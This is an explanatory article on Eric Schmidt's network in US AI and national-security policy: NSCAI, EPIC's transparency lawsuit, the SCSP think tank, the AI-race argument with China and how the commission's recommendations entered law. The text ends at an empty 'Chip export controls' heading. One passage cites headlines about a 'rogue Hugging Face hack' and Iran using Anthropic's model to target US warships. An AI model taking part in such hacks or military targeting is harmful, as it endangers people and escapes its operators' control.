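# Eric Schmidt's influence network in US AI and national-security policy

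## Schmidt's commission, think tank and government roles

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since spent much of his time and some of his fortune advising the US government on artificial intelligence and defence. He chaired a Pentagon advisory board and then a temporary federal commission, and he has also worked from outside government through a philanthropic organisation and a think tank that he funds. Many of the same people have had roles in more than one of these bodies. The bodies differ considerably in legal standing, which affects who picks the members, who pays the staff and how much the public can see.

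### Schmidt's posts

Schmidt joined Google in 2001, served as chief executive for a decade, and then stayed on as executive chairman and technical adviser. His defence work began in 2016, when Ash Carter, then defence secretary, asked him to serve on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon on technology. He chaired it for four years, according to Schmidt Futures, the organisation he and his wife Wendy founded in 2017. Schmidt Futures calls itself philanthropic but operates through a limited liability company. It has helped pay for fellows who worked in federal offices.

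Schmidt next led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, the witness biography for his House testimony in April 2025, dates his leadership of the commission from 2018 to 2021, so he led both it and the board for about two years. In October 2021, as the commission closed, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, to continue the commission's work.

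Schmidt probably still chairs SCSP, although a Chinese technology-news report of 25 June, IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), calls him its former chair. The report covers a talk he gave at SCSP's exhibition in May, and SCSP (2026) called him "SCSP Chair" when it posted a video about the talk on 13 May. He could have resigned in the six weeks between, but nothing in the report suggests that he did, and it gives no source for calling him the former chair. It also describes the exhibition as the second of its kind, while SCSP counts it as the third.

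### How the commission worked

Congress created NSCAI through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. It asked the commission to consider how the United States should advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs" of the country. Congress listed nine subjects for review, including the ethics of military AI, and set an end date of October 2020, which it later extended by a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group that later sued the commission, provides a detailed record of its workings.

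Fourteen officials chose the commission's 15 members: the secretaries of defense and commerce, and the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each of six congressional committees. Both parties therefore had a say, and Schmidt did not choose his colleagues. As of December 2019, four members worked for large sellers of cloud computing, the rented data-centre capacity on which most AI runs: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; and Andrew Moore, head of Google's cloud AI business. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture investor that serves the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a private venture firm. The vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense, and most of the others came from research institutes, universities or earlier government jobs. The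 number of members from industry later contributed to complaints about conflicts of interest.

The staff, led by executive director Ylli Bajraktari, did the day-to-day work. Bajraktari had been chief of staff to the national security adviser H.R. McMaster. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, he thanks federal departments for lending civilian and military personnel, who worked alongside the commission's full-time employees. One of the borrowed staff was a judge from the patent office. The commissioners split into four working groups, and in the first year they heard more than 100 briefings, some classified.

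After an interim report in 2019, the commission issued its first set of recommendations in March 2020 and planned to add more each quarter. Levine (2020) explains in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that it wanted to keep up with the federal budget calendar and the pace of AI. The commission approved its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters, about half on defence and intelligence and half on technological competition, chiefly with China. It also includes "blueprints" with detailed steps for each agency, a table of proposed funding and draft legislative language that a congressional office could copy directly into a bill.

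NSCAI could make recommendations to the president and Congress, but it could not make rules or bind any agency, so every proposal in the report needed someone else to adopt it.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, and its working groups met far more often. It announced none of these meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and opened none to the public. EPIC requested records from the Pentagon in February 2019 and from the commission in September. It still hadn't received them on 27 September 2019, when it sued the Pentagon, the commission and Schmidt.

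EPIC relied on two statutes. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency, with exemptions for classified and certain other material. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires committees that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish their documents without waiting for a request.

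EPIC first sought a preliminary injunction to speed up the release of records before the court decided the case. Judge Trevor McFadden refused it on 16 October 2019 because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. He left the legal question undecided and put the remaining arguments on a fast timetable.

McFadden ruled on 3 December that NSCAI was an agency subject to FOIA, writing that "Congress could have hardly been clearer." The government had argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to release records. But FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described NSCAI in nearly those words in a 2018 act. The same act exempted a different body from FOIA but not NSCAI.

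The ruling forced the commission to release records of its past work. EPIC received the first 105 pages in late January 2020, and the commission made 14 releases by the end of February 2021. They included agendas and papers from closed meetings, a draft of its preliminary report, and emails of Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore. They also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. The releases were useful to outsiders but slow, and papers from the March 2019 plenary came out only in April 2020. The commission also blacked out the names in an email exchange about a footnote attacking Europe's data-protection law.

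FOIA did not give the public access to NSCAI's meetings. The government now argued that the commission could not be an advisory committee, with a duty to open its meetings, because the court had just ruled that it was an agency. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), issued by McFadden on 1 June, rejects this argument. He saw no conflict between a duty to release old records and a duty to publish new ones, and he ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available as it worked.

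In the same ruling, EPIC lost its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows lawsuits against government bodies that meet a narrower definition of an agency. Courts ask whether a body can investigate or make "final and binding" decisions, and McFadden held that NSCAI did not qualify. He relied partly on a precedent about expert panels that reviewed grant applications for a federal health institute. Those panels were not agencies, even though the institute might be "greatly influenced" by their views. Schmidt's commission could likewise hope for a great deal of influence, but it had no legal authority.

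The June ruling meant the commission had to deliberate in public for the last nine months before its final report, and EPIC used that opportunity to submit comments asking for firm legal limits on government use of AI. The report recommended several safeguards, including risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems, but it proposed no binding limits of the kind EPIC wanted and did not back a ban on autonomous weapons. It is unclear how the suit formally ended, since EPIC's history of the case runs to the commission's closing in October 2021 and lists no settlement.

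### From commission to think tank

The commission's mandate expired on 1 October 2021. Four days later, SCSP announced in a press release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), that Schmidt would chair the new body and Bajraktari would run it. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue Its Work* that the team behind the final report would carry on and that Schmidt was committing his own money.

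He recruited four advisers with good standing in both parties. Robert Work came from the commission. Michèle Flournoy had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Barack Obama, Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser under Donald Trump, and Mac Thornberry had been the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee.

SCSP's model dates to 1956, when Nelson Rockefeller, heir to an oil fortune and later vice president, launched the Special Studies Project, a private inquiry into America's problems directed by Henry Kissinger, then an academic. Bajraktari told senators in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that he and Schmidt set up SCSP at Kissinger's urging. SCSP credits the Rockefeller project with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, and sees "the same potential" in itself. That is SCSP's own reading of history, but it leaves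 little doubt that SCSP wants to influence both parties.

The overlap in staff is easy to document. An earlier team page from SCSP has 14 people besides Bajraktari who had worked for the commission, many of them in much the same job:

| Person | At NSCAI | At SCSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ylli Bajraktari | Executive director | President and chief executive |
| Michael Gable | Chief of staff | Chief operating officer |
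| Angela Ponmakha | Director of operations | Chief of staff |
| Michael Lueptow | General counsel | Legal director |
| Tara Rigler | Director of strategy, communication and engagement | Vice president, communications |
| Brandon Mckee | Director for legislative affairs | Senior director, government affairs |

Gable had also been director of operations at the Defense Innovation Board, so he has worked in all three bodies. At least one person who moved from the commission to SCSP spent part of 2021 at the National Security Council in between. SCSP's newer team page, *Who We Are*, lists 44 staff below the chief executive, 12 of them from the commission. Five former commissioners, including Horvitz, Moore and Darby, appear in its long list of current and past expert advisers. Counting Schmidt and Work, seven of the original 15 commissioners have had some role at SCSP.

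SCSP's money comes mainly from Schmidt. It is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and Fortune (2025) described Schmidt as SCSP's "major funder". The size of his contribution is hard to judge because SCSP gives no budget on its home page or team page. SCSP also earns income from selling exhibition space and sponsorships.

SCSP's most visible activity is now the AI+ Expo, a yearly technology fair in Washington. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* advertises more than 18,000 registered attendees, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors, with booth prices from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for the largest pitch. The attendance figures come from the organiser's own sales page and are harder to check than the guest list. For the May 2026 fair, Bajraktari (2026), in *The Countdown is On*, announced four members of Congress, the chairman of the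 Securities and Exchange Commission and a Commerce Department under secretary, along with demonstrations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Google returned as a sponsor, and George Washington University listed Microsoft, Meta and the Defense Department among the exhibitors. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, wrote that the previous year's fair felt like a "parallel AI universe", where military officers and procurement officials talked about winning a race with China and nobody brought up copyright. The next fair is due on 24 and 25 May 2027.

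A commission of 15 federal appointees could hardly have run an event like that. Congress set NSCAI's agenda and end date. As a private organization, SCSP chooses its own subjects, which now extend beyond both AI and national security, and it has no end date. In exchange, it gave up advantages such as the commission's official standing as an adviser to Congress and the president.

The commission's disclosure duties also ended. McFadden's rulings rested on the statute in which Congress established the commission within the executive branch, and no such statute covers SCSP, a think tank founded by a private citizen. SCSP does not have to release its emails under FOIA or open its meetings under FACA. Ponmakha, whose job at the commission included ensuring that it complied with FACA, now works for SCSP. SCSP's advisers first met on 26 October 2021, with Schmidt as chair, to review the staff's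 research plans. SCSP (2021) described the meeting in a press release the next day and was not required to release anything more.

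## The argument that the United States must win an AI race with China

Schmidt, his commission and his think tank have all argued that the country that leads in AI will also lead the world economically and militarily, and that China could soon take the AI lead from the United States. They conclude that the US government must spend more, hire more technical people and adopt AI faster. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, at the front of the commission's 2021 final report, summarizes the argument. The think tank, SCSP, added to it in 2022, and Schmidt has since changed parts of it.

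### What winning would mean

Schmidt and Work reasoned that AI is part of so many other technologies that a lead in AI would bring an advantage in the rest. They also expected hostile states, criminals and terrorists to use AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and cheap drones, and thought that only a military that used AI throughout could defend against them. Work went further when SCSP released a report in September 2022. He told journalists that the competition would determine the century's greatest economic and military powers, according to the briefing transcript, the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022).

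When one of the journalists asked what winning would look like, Schmidt answered with "platform wars" and gave two examples: Huawei, which got so far ahead in 5G mobile networks that Western governments had to ban the best equipment available, and TikTok. Bajraktari wanted the country to get AI, chips and 5G right "so we're not 5G'd again". Work wanted the United States to control the world's digital infrastructure. He said that if it lost, China would control that infrastructure, American companies would lose trillions of dollars in revenue, and Beijing could run surveillance on a global scale.

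On this account, winning means holding a dominant position indefinitely. Unlike the race to the moon, this race has no end point, so there is never an obvious moment to slow down and attend to safety.

Some analysts doubt that the two countries are in the same race. In June 2026, Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed the countries' differing strategies on a podcast from Brookings, a Washington think tank. According to the episode summary, the United States leads in software and in agentic models, which carry out tasks on their own, while China leads in physical AI such as robots. If that is right, there is no single answer to which country is ahead. But Schmidt expects robots and drones to do most of the fighting in future wars, so a Chinese lead in physical AI would worry him more than a lead in chatbots.

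### China's progress and its use of AI

Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and took seriously its ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. Schmidt was a little more cautious when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2021 that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10" (China Economic Review, *Ex-Google CEO stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*). He added that China was well ahead in face recognition. When the commission approved its report a week later, he said the United States was ahead "but that they are catching up" (Defense One, *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*).

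Bajraktari stressed China's published targets, which included global leadership in AI by 2030 and a leading role in technical standards by 2035. Schmidt disagreed with Americans who expected China's domestic troubles to hold it back. He thought those troubles would push Beijing to invest more in AI, chips and biology, because it saw those industries as the solution.

This part of the argument has held up best. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the American lead in frontier AI at about six months (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). That is one person's estimate, but it matches Schmidt's current figure.

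The argument about values is weaker. In 2020 Schmidt warned of China's "high-tech authoritarianism" and called for billions more in research funding (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). In the 2021 letter, he and Work called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" and said that China was increasingly exporting such tools. Andrew Moore, the commissioner from Google, called China's surveillance experiments Orwellian and praised American companies for their caution with face recognition.

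China's surveillance at home does not by itself show that a Chinese lead would make other countries repressive, because governments that buy Chinese systems still choose how to use them. An American lead would not guarantee restraint either. Defense One noted that the Department of Homeland Security was planning to collect biometric data from all non-citizens passing through US ports, while the country had no national privacy law. Schmidt and Work partly accepted this point. They wrote that nobody should assume technology will favour democracy, and they called for privacy-protecting standards as well as faster development.

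### Why the government should pay

The case for substantial federal action depends on the claim that private companies can't keep the United States ahead by themselves. In talking points from September 2019, which were among the emails that EPIC obtained through its lawsuit, the commission argued that companies spend far more on research than the government does, but markets reward work that pays off soon, so somebody else has to fund basic research.

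Schmidt had questioned a stronger version of this claim a month earlier. Commenting on a draft statement of the commission's beliefs, he disagreed that applied research was advancing at the expense of basic research. He thought both were accelerating, even though industry was hiring some academics. The 2021 letter instead emphasizes that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. It also says that the United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and that most of the world's supply came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China.

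The worry that frontier AI gets too little investment now looks dated. A commentary in Fortune (2026) forecast that capital spending by big American technology companies would reach $1 trillion this year, 25 times the $40 billion that the commission wanted for federal AI research. Public funding is easier to justify for basic science and chip factories, because companies can spend heavily on data centres and still buy their chips from Taiwan.

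Besides the research money, Schmidt and Work asked for a White House technology council, a digital service academy, a civilian reserve of technologists and about $35 billion for domestic chipmaking. They wanted the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and envisioned "hundreds of billions" in federal spending in the years ahead. Their letter does not mention export controls, but the report's later chapters recommend working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China.

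They also wanted more skilled immigration. In the 2019 emails, Schmidt acknowledged that foreign students sometimes carry knowledge home, but he thought the gains "broadly outweigh the losses". Chinese researchers working in the United States would otherwise do their research in China, where it might not be open. His approach to the race therefore depended on American universities staying open to Chinese scientists.

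### Regulation and pauses

Schmidt's scepticism about regulation came partly from the same comparison with China. He wrote in August 2019 that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China because of "lack of regulations" and a forgiving start-up market. VentureBeat (2019) reported that he warned against overregulation in a speech at Stanford that October.

Schmidt was blunter in a December 2021 interview, where he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" and then working out how to regulate it. He said that acting earlier would slow everybody down and that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation." The Tech Transparency Project quotes the interview in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a critical 2024 account that is mainly about his investments linked to China. When researchers and executives proposed a six-month pause on developing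 new generative AI models in 2023, he said it would "simply benefit China," according to the same watchdog.

The objection to a pause has some merit if the lead is short. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, a six-month pause would give up half of a one-year lead or a quarter of a two-year lead. But Bajraktari himself says that China often steals technology or "distills" it, which means training one model on the output of another, and then sells the result cheaply. If Chinese labs rely heavily on American models, a pause in the United States would slow them too, though outsiders can't easily tell how heavily they rely on them.

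Schmidt also underrated Chinese regulation. China's rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. In February 2020, at a public session his commission held at the Munich Security Conference, he had already heard Fu Ying describe China's new rules on children's personal data. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, heads a research centre, CISS, at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The centre's account, *CHINA AND THE US SHOULD JOIN HANDS IN AI GOVERNANCE* (2020), says Schmidt replied that privacy was a promising subject for cooperation between the two countries.

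By September 2026, harmful incidents involving AI had occurred. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, opened a panel discussion in Washington by reading out recent headlines, including one about a "rogue Hugging Face hack" involving OpenAI and another about Iran using Anthropic's model to target US Navy warships. Schmidt had recommended in 2021 that rules come after harms, and this order left members of Congress rushing out bills, some in direct response to the incidents.

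Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told the panel that haste had already weakened safeguards. Her example was a data centre in Memphis that harmed nearby residents after officials cut short the permitting process. Hendrix had asked the panellists to leave China aside, so Duffy's example supports the claim that rushing does damage, but not the claim that talk of a race with China caused the rush.

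Schmidt and Work did support limits on military AI. Schmidt helped draft the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. In 2022, Work suggested that rival powers might discuss arms control for systems able to launch a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike on their own, since they would all be safer without such systems.

### Competitor or enemy

Schmidt was already urging Americans to work with Chinese scientists in the Stanford speech of October 2019, while he chaired the commission. He travelled to Beijing that November, two weeks after he and Work told Congress that AI "cannot be separated from emerging strategic competition with China."

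Schmidt met Fu in Beijing. According to her centre's summary, as quoted by the Tech Transparency Project, he said the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and "should allow China to develop artificial intelligence technology and applications." The host of the meeting wrote the summary, so Schmidt's exact words are uncertain. Calling China a competitor is consistent with the 2021 letter, which describes it as the "principal strategic competitor" of the United States. It is harder to reconcile allowing China to develop AI with limiting its access to chips, which he says he favoured while on the commission. He may have been thinking only of civilian uses.

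He was harsher before Congress, telling a House committee on China in May 2023 that the competition would decide "the future of free societies". He probably softens his message somewhat for Chinese audiences, but that does not fully explain the difference, because the Stanford audience was American, and so was the main audience for his clearest departure from the 2021 argument.

### The 2025 paper on superintelligence

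Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Nolan (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that the three warned an American "Manhattan Project" to build it first could backfire. China would notice a project of that size and, if it expected permanent American domination to follow, would have good reason to attack before the project succeeded.

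They proposed to turn this threat into a deterrent, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Any state that bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first through spying and hacking and, in the extreme case, by striking data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but here rivals must act before the dangerous system exists, so they have to detect the attempt in time. That may be difficult, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside. Thom Shanker, who interviewed Schmidt at SCSP's fair in May 2026, asked how deterrence could work when neither side can count the other's AI. Schmidt talked about robots and training data but did not really answer the question.

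The paper departs from "we must win" by treating too complete a victory as dangerous. But it does not abandon the competition, and it calls for more chipmaking in the United States and tighter security to keep advanced chips from rogue actors. Schmidt raised the same fear at SCSP's fair in June 2025, where, Fortune reported, he described a hypothetical rival only about six months behind the United States.

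### Schmidt's remarks in 2026

According to the automatic transcript of his May 2026 talk, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt said the latest analysis put China within six months of the United States in AI, "a nanosecond" in his industry. He said he had thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its V4 model. Schmidt said Chinese engineers had used clever software to get around the limits of slower, domestically made Ascend chips.

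Schmidt said he had strongly favoured chip controls and that they appeared to have worked, but were "largely beginning to not work". Sullivan credits the American lead largely to better access to chips. He says that China makes only about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, although smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If he is right, better enforcement could reduce much of the problem, but it would not address the software improvements that Schmidt described.

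Schmidt welcomed real competitors but disliked China's effort to spread its open models around the world. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can run or alter it. His complaint drew attention in China that June, and the transcript confirms IT之家's account that he objected to the models being "not controlled in any way by us."

This was partly a complaint about lost American influence, but Schmidt also made a safety argument later in the talk, which appears in a second, rougher transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He argued that a terrorist could modify a published model and that, unlike with the leading American models, the authorities would have no company to call. He thought many governments would have to agree on a response, but he compared such agreements to OPEC, the oil cartel, whose members can gain by cheating.

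He sounded more conciliatory at a conference in San Francisco on 22 October. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), he said that the AI competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy and that the two should work together through rational dialogue. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in quoting such lines, and its summary is only a few sentences long. The remarks are still believable, because he had called for international agreement on limits to AI in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Tang's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025). That December, the state broadcaster CGTN's *Former Google CEO urges closer China-U.S. ties despite systemic differences* (2025) also reported that he called for closer cooperation.

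He also predicted in October that most countries would end up using Chinese models, which four years earlier he would have called losing the platform war. Bajraktari's position has changed less. At Harvard on 5 October, he described the race as "neck and neck" and wanted the United States to be more "aggressive" in building a shared set of technologies with its allies.

### Whether the race is self-fulfilling

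Fu made an early version of this criticism on a panel with Schmidt and Kissinger in Beijing in November 2019. Fu (2019), in *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, argued that the two countries depended on each other because American companies led in semiconductors and China had the largest market of users. If Washington insisted on cutting ties, China would have to find other partners or solve its problems alone, and American companies would lose influence. She was defending her own government's interests, but DeepSeek's use of Chinese chips is close to what she predicted.

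The chronology supports Schmidt's side. China announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015 and its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, a year before Congress created the commission. So American talk of a race can't have created China's ambition, though chip controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to replace American hardware.

The commentary in Fortune recommends cooperating with leading Chinese labs on safety and treating open models as a global public good. The usual reply is that China might accept American restraint without restraining itself. Sullivan did not think Beijing was ready in October for an agreement to pace frontier AI, but he expected the two governments to negotiate eventually.

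Sullivan accepts much of the case that Schmidt and Work made in 2021. He wants the United States to stay ahead and thinks access to chips is the main reason it still is. But he rejects the idea that safeguards must wait. He argued at Harvard that Americans distrust AI because its makers have warned of mass unemployment and extinction, and that a credible safety plan could win enough public support to speed up innovation. The Harvard Crimson quoted him as saying that avoiding a race to the bottom is "perhaps the most important race of them all".

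## How the network's recommendations reached law and policy

The commission's recommendations were not binding, so it tried to make them easy to adopt. It drafted bills and executive orders, timed them to the yearly budget cycle, and worked closely with two members of Congress who had helped create it. This approach worked well for modest changes at the Pentagon but much less well for expensive programmes. On chip subsidies, the commission joined a campaign that others had already started.

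### From draft text to the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) suited NSCAI because Congress passes one every year. Committees in each chamber write a version, members add amendments, and negotiators settle a final text, so a proposal can drop out at several points. The commission's *First Quarter Recommendations*, from March 2020, included an appendix of legislative language. While Congress was working on that year's bill, the commission urged it to keep provisions for more university AI research and for a committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials to guide AI priorities, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*.

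The NDAA for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, included the National AI Initiative Act. The act set up a network of research institutes and a coordinating office at the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, launched the coordinating office on 12 January, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021). The commission can't take credit for all of this, because Congress already had a model for the institutes. Peterson (2021) notes in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that they echoed a quantum research programme from 2019.

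After the final report came out in March 2021, Bajraktari said the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defence bill (Defense Daily, *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*). Their main allies were Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, the senior members of the House subcommittee on military technology, who had sponsored the commission's creation in 2018. According to Langevin's announcement, which Vote Smart reproduces, they offered 11 amendments based on the commission's recommendations, and the House Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote. One amendment created a chief digital recruiting officer at the Pentagon.

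That record is good evidence that the commission supplied the text, but weaker evidence that Schmidt changed anyone's mind. Langevin and Stefanik had set up the commission because they were already worried that the country was falling behind in AI.

President Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022 on 27 December 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* lists the act's AI provisions, which required the Pentagon to set AI objectives and measure progress towards them, make contracting easier for AI companies, and train generals and senior civilians in new technology. All three requirements resemble requests that Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) made to two House subcommittees in March 2021 in their *Joint Written Testimony*.

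Section 247 of the same act named the commission and required the defence secretary to report annually for two years to the congressional defence committees on every recommendation that concerned the Pentagon. According to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, the Pentagon could accept a recommendation and supply a timetable and a list of resources. It could also reject one as inadvisable or unfeasible, or say that it was already doing the work, but it had to justify either answer. Annual briefings also had to cover the funding for each activity. These requirements gave the commission's advice some practical force, although the Pentagon did not have to adopt any of it.

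Executive orders were a harder route. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) contains a complete draft order creating a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, including a provision for its outside advisers' travel expenses. No president appears to have signed it.

### Counting the results

Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, reported that the fiscal 2021 act included "over 19" of the commission's recommendations, by the commission's own count. Nobody can turn that figure into a success rate, partly because the total number of recommendations is unclear. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* put the number in the final report at more than 60, while Marine Corps Times (2021) wrote of hundreds, perhaps because one counted broad proposals and the other counted every step for every agency. The 19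 also came from earlier batches of advice, since the act passed two months before the final report.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body that Congress created to advise on cybersecurity, offers an example of how adoption could be better documented. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the same defence act. It also reported that commissions that did not follow a disaster have historically had about 31 per cent of their recommendations adopted in full. Solarium has kept a public tally ever since, and its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that about 35 per cent of its 82 original recommendations had been fully implemented. The section 247 reports could have provided a similar tally for the Pentagon's share of Schmidt's recommendations, but Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish them.

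### The CHIPS and Science Act

The commission asked for a 40 per cent refundable tax credit for chip plants and "at least $15 billion" in subsidies, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021). The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in July 2022, gave a 25 per cent credit and $39 billion in manufacturing grants. It also funded research, bringing the usual total to about $52 billion, excluding the credit.

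A company spending $10 billion on a plant would have received a $4 billion credit under the commission's proposal, compared with $2.5 billion under the law. But Congress provided $24 billion more in grants than the commission's minimum. Overall, the law was more generous than the commission's minimum package if qualifying investment totalled less than $160 billion, and less generous above that. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent for plants on which construction begins by the end of 2026, according to an update to ITIF (2024), bringing it close to the 40 per cent the commission proposed.

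Congress broadly did what Schmidt's commission recommended, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (July 2023) makes the fullest case that he influenced that outcome. Its account begins in 2019, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, proposed $100 billion in federal technology funding and said he had "received input" from Schmidt. Peterson adds that Schumer first discussed the idea at a conference the commission hosted. Schumer and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the proposal in 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act, but that version died in committee.

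In April 2021, Schmidt and a group of former national security officials wrote to Biden to support the bill and funding for chipmaking. Schumer and Khanna reintroduced the bill a week later, and the Senate then added it to a larger package. Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments to the package drew on the commission's recommendations. After the Senate passed the package, Schmidt told Nikkei Asia the commission had "played a big role". He continued his advocacy in 2022 with another letter to congressional leaders, a panel for the commerce secretary, and an article and a letter in the Wall Street Journal.

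The watchdog also suggests that Schmidt may have inspired the bill's title, because he had co-written a 2017 article praising the 1945 government report *Science – The Endless Frontier*. This is weak evidence, since the report was published and Schumer's office could have found it without him.

A larger problem is that the Tech Transparency Project's account lists the $52 billion for semiconductors among the core provisions of the Endless Frontier Act, while Peterson's report from March 2021 treats the two as separate efforts. The Endless Frontier Act was about research spending. The chip programmes came from another 2020 bill, the *CHIPS for America Act*, which already included an investment tax credit. Congress authorised the programmes in the fiscal 2021 defence act, as its audit office, the GAO, confirms, and funded them through the 2022 law. By the time the commission's final report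 appeared, the programmes had been authorised and the commission was asking Congress to fund them. Its earlier advice may have helped get them authorised, but the Tech Transparency Project's account doesn't show that.

Other pressures were also strong. A chip shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, a figure that Schmidt and Work cited. According to VentureBeat, Biden had already pledged support for $32 billion to deal with the shortage when the commissioners met to approve their report. Chipmakers had the most to gain from subsidies and had their own lobby. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) describes the programme as "originally conceived and authorized during the first Trump Administration". The association wrote this just after Trump's re-election, when it had good reason to flatter him, but the dates support its claim.

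Schmidt probably helped shape the research half of the law, and he was one of many people pushing for the chip half. Both he and his critics have an interest in making his part sound large. The research half, where the evidence of his influence is better, has also done worse since. Congress appropriated the chip money in 2022 but only authorised much of the research spending, setting a ceiling and leaving the actual money to later budgets. SCSP complained two years later that the act remained underfunded. America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund backed by Schmidt, hoped to work with the new programmes.

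### Research money, computing and a digital academy

Federal spending fell well short of the commission's biggest request, which was $40 billion a year for AI research, made up of $32 billion for civilian agencies by 2026 and $8 billion for the Pentagon by 2025. By Peterson's figures, the three main civilian agencies spent a little over $1 billion in fiscal 2021, so the plan required civilian spending to double every year for five years. At that rate it would have reached $16 billion by fiscal 2025, but the actual figure was about $3.3 billion, a fifth of the target, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. SCSP (2024) had itself conceded that spending fell "far short". Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, which may have made public funding seem less urgent to Congress, although CSIS makes much the same case for public funding as the commission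 did.

The proposal for a shared computing resource led to a pilot, which is much less than the permanent national infrastructure in the commission's report. Academic researchers often can't afford the computing power that AI companies have, and the commission wanted a national system to provide it, along with data sets and places to test new systems. In the fiscal 2021 defence act, Congress told the National Science Foundation to set up a task force to plan the system. The foundation opened the pilot in January 2024, with federal agencies and companies contributing computing time.

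Congress seems to have dropped the digital service academy, a school that would have trained technologists for government much as military academies train officers. Stanford HAI's list for fiscal 2022 doesn't include the school, but it does include new federal job categories for software and data staff and the formal establishment of a Naval Community College that teaches AI among other subjects. These measures are cheaper and easier than founding an academy, but they leave most of the recruitment problem unsolved.

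### Chip export controls

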